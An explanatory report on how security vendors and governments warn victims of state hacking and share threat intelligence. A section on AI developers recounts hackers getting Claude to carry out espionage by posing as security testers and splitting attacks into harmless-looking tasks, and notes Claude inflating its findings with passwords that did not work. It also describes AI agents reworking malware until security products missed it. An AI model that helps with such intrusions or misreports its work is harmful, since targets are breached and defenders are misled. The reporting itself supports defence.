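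The emails linked to a specially built website where customers could read the messages that the hackers had taken, which victims can rarely do. A company could check there whether it had sent Microsoft a password or a description of a weakness in its network, but many recipients did not trust the link.

The link in Microsoft's warning email led to an address on Power Apps, a Microsoft service on which customers can build their own applications, that did not look like an official Microsoft site. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed for sending out hack email warnings*, one customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether anyone could confirm that the email was real. The customer was suspicious because the email asked for the organisation's customer number and the email addresses of senior staff or administrators, the web page was almost bare, and a quick search for the email's title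 found nothing.

Urlscan.io, a service that checks whether a website is malicious, received the link more than a hundred times. TechCrunch, which first reported the problem, took this as a sign that many recipients suspected phishing. Some submissions may have come from automatic security tools, but something would have prompted those tools to check it too.

Other customers never saw the email. Microsoft had sent it to the administrators of each "tenant", which is one organisation's part of Microsoft's cloud. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work for Microsoft, pointed out that tenant administrator accounts are supposed to be emergency accounts without a mailbox. Organisations that had followed this advice were therefore less likely to get the warning. BornCity's *Midnight Blizzard hack* reports that some notices went uncollected and others went to spam folders.

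Beaumont also complained that Microsoft had not put the notices in its customer portal or asked its account managers to tell customers. He ended up using LinkedIn to tell people to search their email back to the beginning of June. Slashdot's *Microsoft Emails That Warned Customers of Russian Hacks Criticized* summarises TechCrunch's account of his criticism.

Members of Knake's working group found that an account manager, a salesperson who already knows the customer, can deliver a warning effectively. This does not work for private individuals and most small companies, because they sign up through a website or a reseller and have no such contact.

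Organisations can also say in advance where warnings should be sent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a service called Early Warning, with which organisations register their internet addresses and a person to contact. Knake recommends similar registers elsewhere, possibly with help from insurers, who save money if their customers stop an intrusion early. He accepts that only a small minority would sign up.

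### Why a genuine warning looks fake

According to surveys that Knake cites, 65% of Americans trust Google and 58% trust Microsoft, while only 22% trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time. People who ignore a warning from Microsoft generally doubt that Microsoft sent it, rather than thinking that the company is lying.

Recipients have good reason to distrust security warnings. Criminals have long disguised phishing as such warnings, because fear of losing an account makes people click quickly. *Week 20* (2022), from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a phishing email that appeared to come from Microsoft and warned the recipient of a login from Moscow. The recipient's mail system detected that the server was not authorised to send mail for the supposed sender, and moved the email to the spam folder.

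A simple calculation shows how much the fakes matter. If a person can expect *r* genuine warnings and *f* fake ones in a year, and cannot tell them apart, the share that is genuine is

*r ÷ (r + f).*

The numbers below are invented.

| Recipient | Genuine warnings per year | Fake warnings per year | Share that is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account holder | 0.001 | 20 | 0.005% |
| Diplomat | 0.2 | 20 | 1% |
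| Diplomat whose filter stops nine in ten fakes | 0.2 | 2 | 9% |
| Diplomat who sees the warning after logging in to the provider's own website | 0.2 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

The ordinary account holder is right to ignore nearly every such email. Even the diplomat, who can expect one genuine warning every five years, would be wrong 99 times out of 100 if she believed them all. A better filter helps, but it may also block genuine warnings, as happened with some of Microsoft's emails in 2024. The last row is much better because criminals cannot easily put a message on the provider's own website.

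Checking the sender's address is less reliable than it used to be. In May 2026, TechCrunch reported that scammers had for months been sending links from an internal Microsoft address that normally sends real account alerts. Slashdot's *Scammers Are Abusing an Internal Microsoft Account to Send Spam Links* quotes TechCrunch's explanation that the scammers set up new Microsoft accounts and used a loophole to send the emails. A filter that checks only whether the server is authorised, like the check that caught the Swiss email, would probably have let these emails through.

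Clumsy language is also disappearing as a sign of phishing. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2026 describes how AI helps attackers personalise every phishing message and write well in languages they do not know. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the intrusions Microsoft's incident responders investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7%.

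Part of that increase may come from how Microsoft sorts its cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026) also reports that the share for social engineering, the general term for deceiving people, fell from 15% to 7% over the same period. If the two categories do not overlap, their total rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller increase. Either way, recipients have no reason to become less suspicious.

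Other ways of delivering a warning have the same problem. Criminals send fraudulent texts and can make a call appear to come from any number. AI can now imitate a voice or a face. Knake notes that people have even become more sceptical of police officers who come to the door.

### An "amber alert" for hacked accounts

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies, phone makers and the US government develop a warning that people would recognise immediately. It would resemble an Amber Alert, the loud message that American phones display when a child has been abducted, and would be used only in serious cases. The Board also recommended that companies check whether victims in such cases had received their notice, and explain what to do next.

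According to Knake, the existing alert system could not deliver a warning about a hacked mailbox, because it broadcasts to every phone in an area without identifying their owners. Such a warning has to reach only the person whose mailbox was hacked. A new system would need to find that person's phone with almost perfect accuracy, since telling a stranger about the break-in would itself be a breach of privacy.

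The company that runs the mailbox may know only an email address, while the phone's maker knows the device. Neither should hand its customer list to the other. Knake suggests a "data clean room", a sealed computing environment run by a third party, which would work roughly like this:

1. The mail company turns the victim's email address or phone number into a hash, a short fingerprint like those that analysts use for files, and submits it.
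2. The phone maker submits hashes of its own customers' details.
3. The clean room compares them without showing either company the other's data.
4. If two hashes match, the phone maker displays the warning on that customer's phone and the system confirms the match.

Hashing phone numbers would not alone protect the customers, because there are few enough numbers for somebody to hash them all and look up the results. The comparison would have to happen where nobody can copy the hashes.

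The companies would also need technical standards, rules about who may send an alert, and a neutral organisation to run the system. Knake estimates that the founders should put in at least $10 million. They would have to design the system carefully to avoid breaking competition law, since it would require rivals to cooperate.

He doubts that anyone will build it for the small number of victims the Board had in mind. He thinks companies might be more willing to pay for a system that covers any hacked account, and he recommends a trial of the matching technology. For high-profile victims like those of 2023, he thinks better use of the existing channels is enough.

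His more interesting objection is that nobody has shown people would trust a phone alert more than other messages. The US agency responsible for emergency alerts has had to publish a page denying, among other things, that the alerts install malware or activate nanoparticles in vaccines.

Microsoft funded the report and would be an obvious founder of the new system, so a recommendation to start with cheaper improvements suits it. Still, the practical obstacles Knake describes are real. The report also repeats the Board's criticism of how victims were reached in 2023, and some of its other recommendations would cost Microsoft money.

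### Sending people to a page they know

Knake would rather use an email, a text message and an automated phone call to persuade victims to log in to their account in the usual way, where a banner would give the details. None of the messages would need a link, so a suspicious person could ignore every link, as Congressman Bacon did, and still get the whole warning.

Apple also warns people it believes have been attacked with mercenary spyware, which private companies sell to governments. Such spyware can infect an iPhone without the owner tapping on anything. Apple sends an email and a message to the phone, and shows the warning when the owner logs in to the Apple account website, where it advises people to check that the notification is genuine. In April 2024 it sent these notifications to people in 92 countries.

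Shashi Tharoor, an Indian member of parliament, received a warning in October 2023 and posted that he had verified it. Microsoft's customers in 2024 had no comparable way to verify their notice, because it was not in their portal.

Apple's task is simpler in some respects because it makes the phone and its operating system, runs the account, and usually deals directly with the owner. Microsoft often has to warn an employee through an employer's administrator, and the employee may read mail in another company's program. People who use such a program may not visit their mail provider's website for months.

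For victims who do not react, Knake proposes that the provider disable the account or force a password reset. The victim can no longer get mail and goes to the website to find out why. A text message saying that the account is locked is also easier to believe, because the victim can see that it is true. This helps only if the provider explains the real reason after the login, which Microsoft did not do in the Hotmail affair.

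#### Weak points of the banner

Whoever logs in sees the banner, and that could be the hacker. Knake recommends that vendors keep warnings away from hacked accounts and devices, and cites a similar US military rule. The Russian hackers who took over an organisation's Google Workspace account changed or deleted its security alerts, and they might well have removed a banner too. A forced reset reduces this risk if the new login requires something the hackers do not have, such as the victim's phone.

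Locking people out of their accounts can cut off a journalist's mail when she needs it most, and criminals will imitate the lockout message. A lockout seems reasonable when a state is known to have broken into the account, but excessive when the provider has already blocked the phishing email.

The evidence for banners is also thinner than Knake's wording suggests. He calls messages that direct users to a familiar website "a proven effective model", but he cites no measurements, the same kind of evidence he finds missing for phone alerts. He relies instead on the general agreement of his working group, which was drawn largely from the industry. The argument that criminals cannot easily fake a banner is persuasive on its own, but a provider could measure the effect by sending half its notices with a banner and half without, then counting how many recipients in each group secured their accounts.

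### What to do after believing it

A victim who trusts the warning may still not know what to do. Companies often know which resources the hackers opened, but Knake writes that they typically do not tell individual users. The victim gets only general advice, such as changing the password, and cannot judge whether it is enough.

Vendors worry that detailed warnings would reveal how they detect hackers. Knake thinks the industry overstates this risk, and notes that the US government had similar worries that turned out to be largely exaggerated. Google sends warnings in batches because hackers could otherwise work out from the timing which email gave them away, which is a reasonable concern. But a vendor can usually tell someone what the hackers read without explaining how it noticed them, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it showed customers the stolen messages.

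Many people will need help even if they receive good information. Wealthy executives can hire a company to clean up their private accounts, but Knake found few affordable services for anyone else. He recommends that a company responsible for a breach provide this help or pay for it.

He also wants companies to automatically turn on their strictest security settings, such as Google's Advanced Protection and Apple's Lockdown Mode, for people whom hackers have targeted, and let them opt out. People in these programmes should also have to give a postal address, further phone numbers and email addresses, and the name of someone they trust, so that the company has more than one way to reach them next time.

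Apple refers recipients of its spyware notifications to non-profit organisations such as Access Now, which runs a digital security helpline for activists, journalists and human rights defenders. The helpline received 4,337 requests in 2024, though not all of them came from Apple's notifications. Between January and September of that year, Apple gave Access Now $525,000, including $250,000 for the helpline.

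Access Now vets people before helping them and turns away those affiliated with current political officeholders, so politicians like Bacon or Tharoor would probably have to look elsewhere. Bacon could rely on the FBI. But if a politician's own government may have sent the spyware, asking the authorities for help could alert the hackers that they have been discovered.

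## How vendors exchange findings with each other and with governments

A vendor can warn only the victims it has found, and it rarely finds them all. A competitor may have found others, and a government may know from its own spying what the hackers are after. So whether a victim gets a warning can depend on what these organisations tell each other.

A great deal of sharing also goes on inside a single vendor's product, where customers hardly notice it.

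### The vendor as a hub

Suppose an endpoint agent at a law firm records a program contacting an unfamiliar server, and the vendor's analyst recognises the program as a backdoor. She writes a detection rule that makes the agent raise an alarm whenever it detects that program or server, and the vendor sends the rule to all its customers. An unrelated shipping company on another continent is now protected by what the analyst found at the law firm.

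Formal sharing bodies try to do the same by agreement. Many are Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), whose members, usually from one industry, tell each other about attacks.

| Step | Through a vendor's product | Through a sharing body |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | The agent sends its records even if the customer has noticed nothing | A member has to notice the attack |
| Deciding to share | The customer agreed to it when it bought the product | The member decides each time, perhaps after asking its lawyers |
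| Hiding the victim's identity | The vendor leaves the customer's name out of the rule | The member or the body's staff remove the name |
| Looking for other victims | The vendor searches all its customers' telemetry | Each member searches its own records, if it still has them |
| Protecting everyone else | The rule arrives in the product automatically | Each member adds the trace to its own security systems |

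A sharing body depends on members reporting break-ins, but a member has little reason to report during one. Reporting takes time, the break-in may be embarrassing, and the benefit goes mostly to others. A member also can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. The vendor avoids both problems because its customers don't have to notice or report anything.

A vendor can easily share the hash of a malicious file without identifying the victim. But some traces, such as the SolarWinds hackers' server names or COLD RELIC's links, might reveal who had been hacked if the vendor sent them to all its customers. The vendor can describe the hackers' habit instead, as FireEye did in the SolarWinds case.

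Each vendor is a private company and decides what to share, with whom and when. A detection rule may protect a customer without explaining who the hackers are or what else they do. Vendors sell much of that knowledge separately as threat intelligence, which consists of reports and lists of indicators. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) found in *A different cup of TI?* that the leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year for it. Vendors also vet buyers so that hackers cannot easily check whether anyone has detected them. Most vendors publish a small fraction of their reports for marketing, but without the indicators that paying customers get.

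These are sensible business decisions, but they exclude some of the people the reports are about. Civil society was the third most common subject in two leading vendors' reports, yet few human rights groups can spend $100,000 to read them. A vendor's customers can do little except complain or leave, while members of a sharing body may have a say in its rules.

### Exchanges between companies

Analysts at rival companies often know each other and share findings in private groups. An analyst who finds a suspicious server can ask a few trusted contacts at other companies whether they have seen it, and may get an answer within an hour. Membership in these groups depends on personal trust, so a company whose analysts lack the right contacts may not hear about what others have found.

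Networks of companies in the same sector can share information faster than paid services do. The head of threat intelligence at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that the company quite often got information from its network earlier than from the vendors it paid.

Opening a group to everyone does not necessarily make it more useful. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found that the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members, mostly collected data that the security industry already had. To avoid blocking harmless websites, the group automatically checked members' submissions against VirusTotal, and many did not pass. Such a check tends to discard new discoveries, because a malicious site that no security product has recognised yet looks much like a harmless one.

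The group's findings were more often new when they concerned its own subject, COVID-19. Existing abuse-detection services had already identified 58.4% of all the domains on its list when it added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, which made up less than 4% of the list. A group of people who know one subject well can probably add more to what vendors know than a large group that collects everything.

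The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit association of security companies, requires members to contribute their own threat data in return for the other members' data. This gives them a reason to share, though it is easier to supply a thousand hashes of common malware than one good finding about a state hacker.

Companies also contact each other directly, as Mandiant did when it warned BeyondTrust of a possible flaw in September 2026. But this works only if someone knows whom to ask and gets an honest answer, and in 2020 nobody managed to connect the early sightings of the SolarWinds campaign.

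### Microsoft's early-access programme

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month, on a Tuesday. Hackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw Microsoft fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) therefore describes the flaws to other security companies before the release, so their products can block such attacks from the first day.

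Under Microsoft's rules from mid-2026, members get this information six hours, 24 hours or five days before the fixes come out, depending on their tier. Microsoft also invites a few highly trusted members to test the material. Members must sign a confidentiality agreement and write their own protections, and may not make tools for attacking networks.

Members must also send Microsoft comments on the material ten days after the release. After 30 days, they must report which flaws they have written protections for and supply telemetry from those protections. Microsoft then learns about attacks it might otherwise never see, because they hit computers that a competitor protects. Microsoft decides on membership "in its sole discretion".

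Telling companies about a flaw five days early helps them protect their customers, but if the information leaks, hackers have five days to attack everybody else. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, and Microsoft investigated whether somebody in the programme had tipped them off. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (20 August 2025) reported that Microsoft had reduced Chinese companies' early access in July. The new limits apply to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government.

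About a dozen Chinese companies were members. Windows Central reported that they would no longer get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, and would receive only a general description when the fixes came out. Under its later rules, Microsoft gives these companies the description six hours before the fixes come out.

The title of FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, overstates the change. In mid-2026, the MAPP partner list still included Alibaba, Baidu and several smaller Chinese security companies. The change also doesn't prove that any of them leaked the SharePoint flaws, since Microsoft may simply have decided that a company cannot keep a secret from a government that can legally demand it.

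The limits may also leave customers of Chinese security companies, who use Microsoft's software too, exposed for longer. These companies now have six hours instead of up to five days to write a protection, and no code to test it with. A leak through one of them would do less harm than before, but a leak through a member in another country that still gets five days would do as much harm as it did before.

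### Exchanges with the US government

The US government works with private companies through several centres. The cybersecurity agency CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021, and the National Security Agency has a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center that works mainly with the defence industry. Vendors can contribute telemetry that the government does not have, while the government can contribute intelligence from abroad, get warrants and send FBI agents to visit victims.

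Data from companies lets the government recognise large campaigns across industries and CISA and the FBI warn other potential victims, according to Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry coalition for the security of industrial equipment. She was speaking after attacks on water systems in several states in the summer of 2026.

#### Is the information-sharing law in force?

A company that passes on information about an attack may worry that somebody will sue it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits if they voluntarily share indicators of threats, or ways of defending against them, with the government or each other. (Its abbreviation is also CISA, but it has little else in common with the agency.)

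In late November 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress originally passed it for ten years, ending on 30 September 2025. It lapsed briefly during the government shutdown that autumn and again in early 2026, and Congress then extended it to the end of September. A stopgap funding bill extended it again, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) gave the new expiry date as 11 December, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still listed that date on 23 November.

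A longer extension has support but no clear path through Congress. The House of Representatives included an extension until 2035 in its annual defence bill. In a letter of 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep it there, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the Senate had not begun to debate its own defence bill, because a July vote to start the debate had failed.

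Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, also insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the future of the defence bill as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers after the November elections.

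A lapse in the Act would probably do little to stop vendors from collecting their own customers' telemetry or sending them detection rules, because contracts cover that work. Sharing with competitors and the government is more at risk. Comparing how much companies shared before, during and after the two earlier lapses would show how much they rely on the Act. The associations that want the Act renewed have an interest in saying that companies rely on it heavily.

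Even when the Act is in force, some obstacles remain. It was in force in 2023, when Microsoft recommended that the government get a warrant for the names of hacked employees. An indicator such as a server's address is much easier to share than a victim's name, but the government needs the name to warn the victim.

#### Gold Eagle

In 2026, the government added Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with the help of AI. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can choose to take part. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse checks reports, removes duplicates and helps distribute fixes.

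Gold Eagle deals with flaws that hackers might exploit, whereas a vendor's warning concerns hackers who have already targeted somebody. Gold Eagle still depends on the same law. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration considered the programme "fundamentally at risk" if the Act expired.

### How much two vendors' findings overlap

The best public measurements, although old, suggest that large vendors find different hackers. This would give vendors findings to exchange and customers a reason to use more than one vendor.

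Comparing expensive vendors is difficult because their contracts forbid customers from sharing the data. Bouwman and colleagues got around this by having one researcher work as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market leaders, which the study does not name. The intern analysed the data there and gave the other researchers only the totals. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and contained 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators.

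Both vendors claimed to track 22 of the same hacking groups. On average, 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes listed as indicators for these groups appeared in both vendors' data. The largest overlap for any group was 21%, for internet addresses.

When both vendors listed an indicator, the second typically did so more than a month after the first, though this is a rough figure based on only 44 indicators. Vincenzo Iozzo of CrowdStrike, whom the researchers quote, claims that hackers detected on one machine must scrap all their "offensive infrastructure". The delay qualifies that claim, because hackers can keep using a server against another vendor's customers until that vendor finds it, if it ever does.

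#### Estimating what both vendors missed

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how much both vendors missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Let *a* and *b* be the number of indicators each vendor found, and *m* the number found by both. The estimated total is

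*a × b ÷ m.*

Over five months of 2018, two vendors had 44 indicators in common. These were 13% of the first vendor's indicators and 1.3% of the second's, so the first had about 340 and the second about 3,400. The estimated total, including indicators neither vendor found, is 340 × 3,400 ÷ 44, or about 26,000. Together the vendors had found about 3,700, or 14%.

The estimate assumes that both vendors could see the same attacks, and that an indicator found by one was no more or less likely to be found by the other. If one vendor's customers were mostly in Europe and the other's in Asia, the overlap would be small even if each found most of what happened in its own region, and the estimate would be too high. If both tended to find the same careless hackers, the estimate would be too low.

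The 2.5% to 4.0% overlap is also an estimate of the traces both vendors had, and doesn't directly measure what they knew about hackers or victims. Two vendors could both know a backdoor like BRICKSTORM well and still have no hash in common, because the files differed from victim to victim. The researchers also had to match the vendors' different names for the same groups, and any mistakes would have affected the overlap. They counted only indicators attached to reports, leaving out a larger feed that one vendor offered. The two vendors therefore probably had more knowledge in common than the estimate suggests.

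#### Cheaper feeds

*Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, is a larger study of less exclusive sources. They collected 47 lists of suspicious internet addresses and eight of malicious files, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. They grouped the address lists by the kind of activity reported, then counted how many addresses in each group appeared in only one list.

| Reported activity | Addresses found in only one list |
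|---|---|
| Scanning the internet for weaknesses | 73% |
| Guessing passwords in bulk | 88% |
| Spam, malware servers and other categories | over 97% |

Scanning and password guessing produced more overlap, probably because those who do it contact so many computers that several observers notice them. A spy who breaks into three ministries gives observers far fewer chances to notice.

But an address can also appear on only one list because it was included by mistake. Of the 47 lists, 33 contained at least one address that no internet traffic could have reached at the time, and 21 contained addresses belonging to very popular websites. A customer who adds another list may therefore detect more hackers but also get more false alarms.

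Both studies describe the market in 2018. Google has since bought Mandiant, which put two large collections of evidence under one owner, and the big vendors now have far more customers in the cloud. Newer measurements might show more overlap between vendors, but it would have to increase enormously before any one vendor's data could be considered complete.

#### What a second vendor adds

A customer with two sources of intelligence can therefore expect the second to contain mostly new material. How much the second source improves the customer's chance of learning about a campaign depends on whether the vendors tend to miss the same ones. If each vendor has a 45% chance of noticing a campaign and their chances are independent, at least one will notice it in about 70% of cases (1 − 0.55²). If both rely on endpoint agents and the hackers stay on a firewall that cannot run one, the second vendor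 adds almost nothing. An organisation might benefit more from a second vendor that collects a different kind of record.

The 14 professional users whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed cared little about cost or gaps in a vendor's coverage. They mostly wanted to save their analysts' time, and preferred a short, well-chosen list to a long one full of false alarms. So vendors may be under little pressure from customers to find out what they are missing.

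### AI developers as observers

In the past few years, hackers have begun to use commercial AI models. The companies that run these models can see some of what the hackers do, which gives these companies a different view from any other vendor's.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a detailed account of one case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, it noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes to the Chinese state, was using Claude to break into organisations. The hackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. They divided the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked.

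Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The hackers chose the targets and approved important steps, such as exploiting a flaw or taking data out of a network. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

An endpoint vendor sees what the hackers do to its customers and has to work out which intrusions are part of the same operation. Anthropic could watch the operation from the hackers' side and see them use the same accounts to attack several targets, whichever security products the targets used. Claude had also written notes for the hackers on the systems it had found and the passwords it had stolen.

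In those notes, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. An AI developer that relied on its model's account could therefore warn an organisation about a break-in that never happened. To confirm a break-in, the developer may need evidence from the target's own network, which the target or its security vendor would have to provide.

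#### Whom Anthropic warned

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. It notified the authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate". It did not publicly name any of them or say how many of the roughly 30 targets it told. Some targets may have heard from the authorities instead, or not at all.

An AI developer may also find it hard to get a target to listen to a warning. A ministry that has never been an Anthropic customer, for example, has no contact there and no familiar website where it could check the warning. The developer could solve this by passing the warning through the police or the ministry's own security vendor, provided that somebody there delivers it.

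Anthropic's public report was of limited use to other vendors because it contained no server addresses, file hashes or other indicators they could search for. Anthropic may have given these to its partners privately. MITRE later added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue, so defenders can at least look up the methods. MITRE is slightly more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, describing the group as probably linked to China.

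An AI developer can see only the use of its own models. GTG-1002 could have done some of its work with another company's model, or with one running on the group's own computers, without Anthropic knowing. Still, between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, though not all of them belonged to state hackers.

#### Two views of one operation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that Microsoft had also seen from a different vantage point. A group with suspected links to Russia had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The group redirected guests to its own servers, which tried to infect their phones and laptops. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

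Microsoft published a report on this method in July 2026, calling it CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic published its own findings in September, adding what it had learned from the group's use of Claude, including plans or attacks against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its evidence consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard.

The hackers had also used AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware. When a product did, the agents changed the malware and retested it until no product detected it. A file hash may then be useless within hours of a vendor finding it. If other vendors take a month to list the same hash, as the two in Bouwman and colleagues' study typically did, they will be protecting their customers against a program the hackers have long since replaced.

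## Commercial, legal and political reasons to warn or stay silent

A vendor that discovers an intrusion can warn the victim, give details to paying customers, publish a report and name the government it thinks is responsible. It can do any of these without the others, and it has different interests at stake in each. For example, a vendor risks little by warning a ministry privately, but it may lose its Chinese customers if it publicly accuses China.

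### Publicity and sales

Warnings bring vendors business. An organisation that first hears of a break-in from a vendor often needs investigators straight away, and it has just learned that the vendor noticed something its own security product missed.

Published reports are also advertising. Buyers can't easily measure how well a security product works, so vendors have to show their skill in other ways. The political scientists Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* that a detailed report on a dramatic break-in demonstrates this skill, because readers who see a vendor's analysts take apart a state's hacking tools will trust them to protect a business. They quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, who wrote in 2015 that such a report was intended as "a PR-coup" that would win the company respect in the industry and new subscribers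 for its private reports.

Paying subscribers may have been searching for the hackers' servers for weeks by the time a charity reads the free version of a report. Vendors can answer that subscriptions pay for the research. Maschmeyer and colleagues also accept that even reports written as marketing help people who never buy anything.

Sales incentives can affect the advice a victim gets. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) found in *Lessons Lost* that many investigators install an endpoint agent to examine a breach, and that victims often pay to keep it afterwards. Some investigators get a fee from the agent's maker for these sales. A victim therefore has reason to seek a second opinion before buying. But the sale also gives the vendor a sensor in a network that hackers have already targeted, which may help it recognise them elsewhere.

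### When the flaw is the vendor's own

A company that runs mailboxes or cloud services may discover that hackers used its own mistake to reach its customers. To warn those customers fully, the company would have to tell them, and perhaps their lawyers, what it did wrong.

In 2023, hackers read Exchange Online mailboxes with a stolen Microsoft key. On 6 September, Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of the theft. A system that signed login tokens had crashed in April 2021, and the key had ended up by mistake in the crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program that engineers use to find the fault. The dump then went to a debugging system on the company's internet-connected network, which the hackers could reach through an engineer's account.

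Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft acknowledged in November that the article was inaccurate, but it had told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board asked about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose information protected by attorney-client privilege. It corrected the article on 12 March 2024, more than six months after publishing it, but still considered theft through the debugging system the leading hypothesis.

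The Board thought the errors were material. Customers who believe their provider has found and closed a security hole may stop looking for further trouble, and in this case nobody knew whether the hole was closed.

Companies also keep quiet because they are unsure. Microsoft did not yet know the cause, so it put off contacting the US cybersecurity agency CISA until it could confirm more details. Its caution is understandable, because British investigators had already pursued the wrong devices based on its early theory. But CISA was meanwhile trying to reproduce the attack by itself. When the agency finally got in touch, Microsoft confirmed that it had seen this attempt on its systems.

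The Board recommended that cloud providers say from the start what they know and don't know, and correct significant errors promptly. It also wanted them to tell the US government about every suspected state attack on their own systems, even where no law requires it. It recommended that they list their software flaws in CVE, a public catalogue, even when customers have no fix to install.

Other security companies put some pressure on providers whose disclosures are incomplete. In July 2023 the cloud security company Wiz concluded that the stolen key worked for far more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported. Wiz presumably benefited from the publicity, but its finding also gave Microsoft's customers information they needed.

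### Logs that cost extra

The State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion through a log that came with Microsoft's more expensive G5 licence, though the hackers still downloaded about 60,000 emails from that department alone. The Commerce Department did not have the log. The British victims did not have it either, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to check what Microsoft told it about the hackers' earlier activity.

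Microsoft had more information than these customers. It told Commerce that some of its findings came from additional logs that its own teams used to monitor hackers. Commerce received only part of the data, so it had to rely heavily on Microsoft, whose key the hackers had stolen.

Charging for logs earns a provider money, but it means fewer customers can notice what the provider misses. This hurt Microsoft too in 2023, when it learned of the theft of its own key only because one customer had paid for the log and used it well.

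The Cyber Safety Review Board said that selling detailed logs as an extra "should stop." It asked cloud providers to agree with CISA on a minimum standard for logging. The system should record every time anyone, including the provider's own staff, opens a customer's business data. The provider should keep these records for at least six months and give them to the customer for free. The Board also asked FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, to require free access to such logs.

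Microsoft had apparently changed its terms by the time the Board finished its review in March 2024. The Board listed it among the providers that charged for detailed logs, but added "until recently". A provider can still reasonably charge for tools to analyse the logs or for storing them for years, and the Board expected many customers to need extra tools.

Six months of free logs would cover all of a typical espionage case, based on Mandiant's median of 122 days. They would not cover all of a case like BRICKSTORM, where the hackers stayed for an average of 393 days. The victim would have lost the records of roughly the first seven months, including the break-in.

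### Confidentiality and lawyers

A vendor often learns of a break-in while working for the victim under a contract that forbids it to tell others. Even if the contract lets the vendor share traces of the hackers, it may not be free to name the victim. In 2023, Microsoft found it was not free to name the owners of hacked personal accounts to the US government, which wanted to help them.

In the United States, lawyers add a further restriction. Someone who sues a company over a breach can make it hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. An investigator's report that the company ignored a known weakness would be strong evidence against it, so the company tries to protect the report in one of two ways. Attorney-client privilege covers communications with lawyers, including those with consultants the lawyers need in order to give advice. Work-product immunity covers material prepared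 because the company expects a lawsuit. To strengthen its claim to either, the company usually has a lawyer hire and direct the investigators.

Woods and colleagues studied this by interviewing 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 investigators and 16 people in insurance. They presented their twelve initial findings to practitioners in an online workshop and dropped one after participants contradicted it.

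An insured company that discovers a breach typically calls a hotline answered by a law firm. The lawyers recommend investigators from the insurer's approved list, often at a discount of around 30%. Of 24 insurers' lists checked in 2022, 15 included Unit 42, 13 included CrowdStrike and 10 included Mandiant. So the lawyers' habits affect some of the vendors best placed to recognise one attacker at several victims.

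Most of the lawyers discouraged formal written reports. Several blamed recent court rulings, particularly one over a breach at the bank Capital One. One lawyer estimated that investigators wrote a report in 75% of cases before that ruling, and have written none in at least 75% of cases since. An investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to list everything the client had done wrong. These figures are individual estimates, but investigators and regulators described the same trend.

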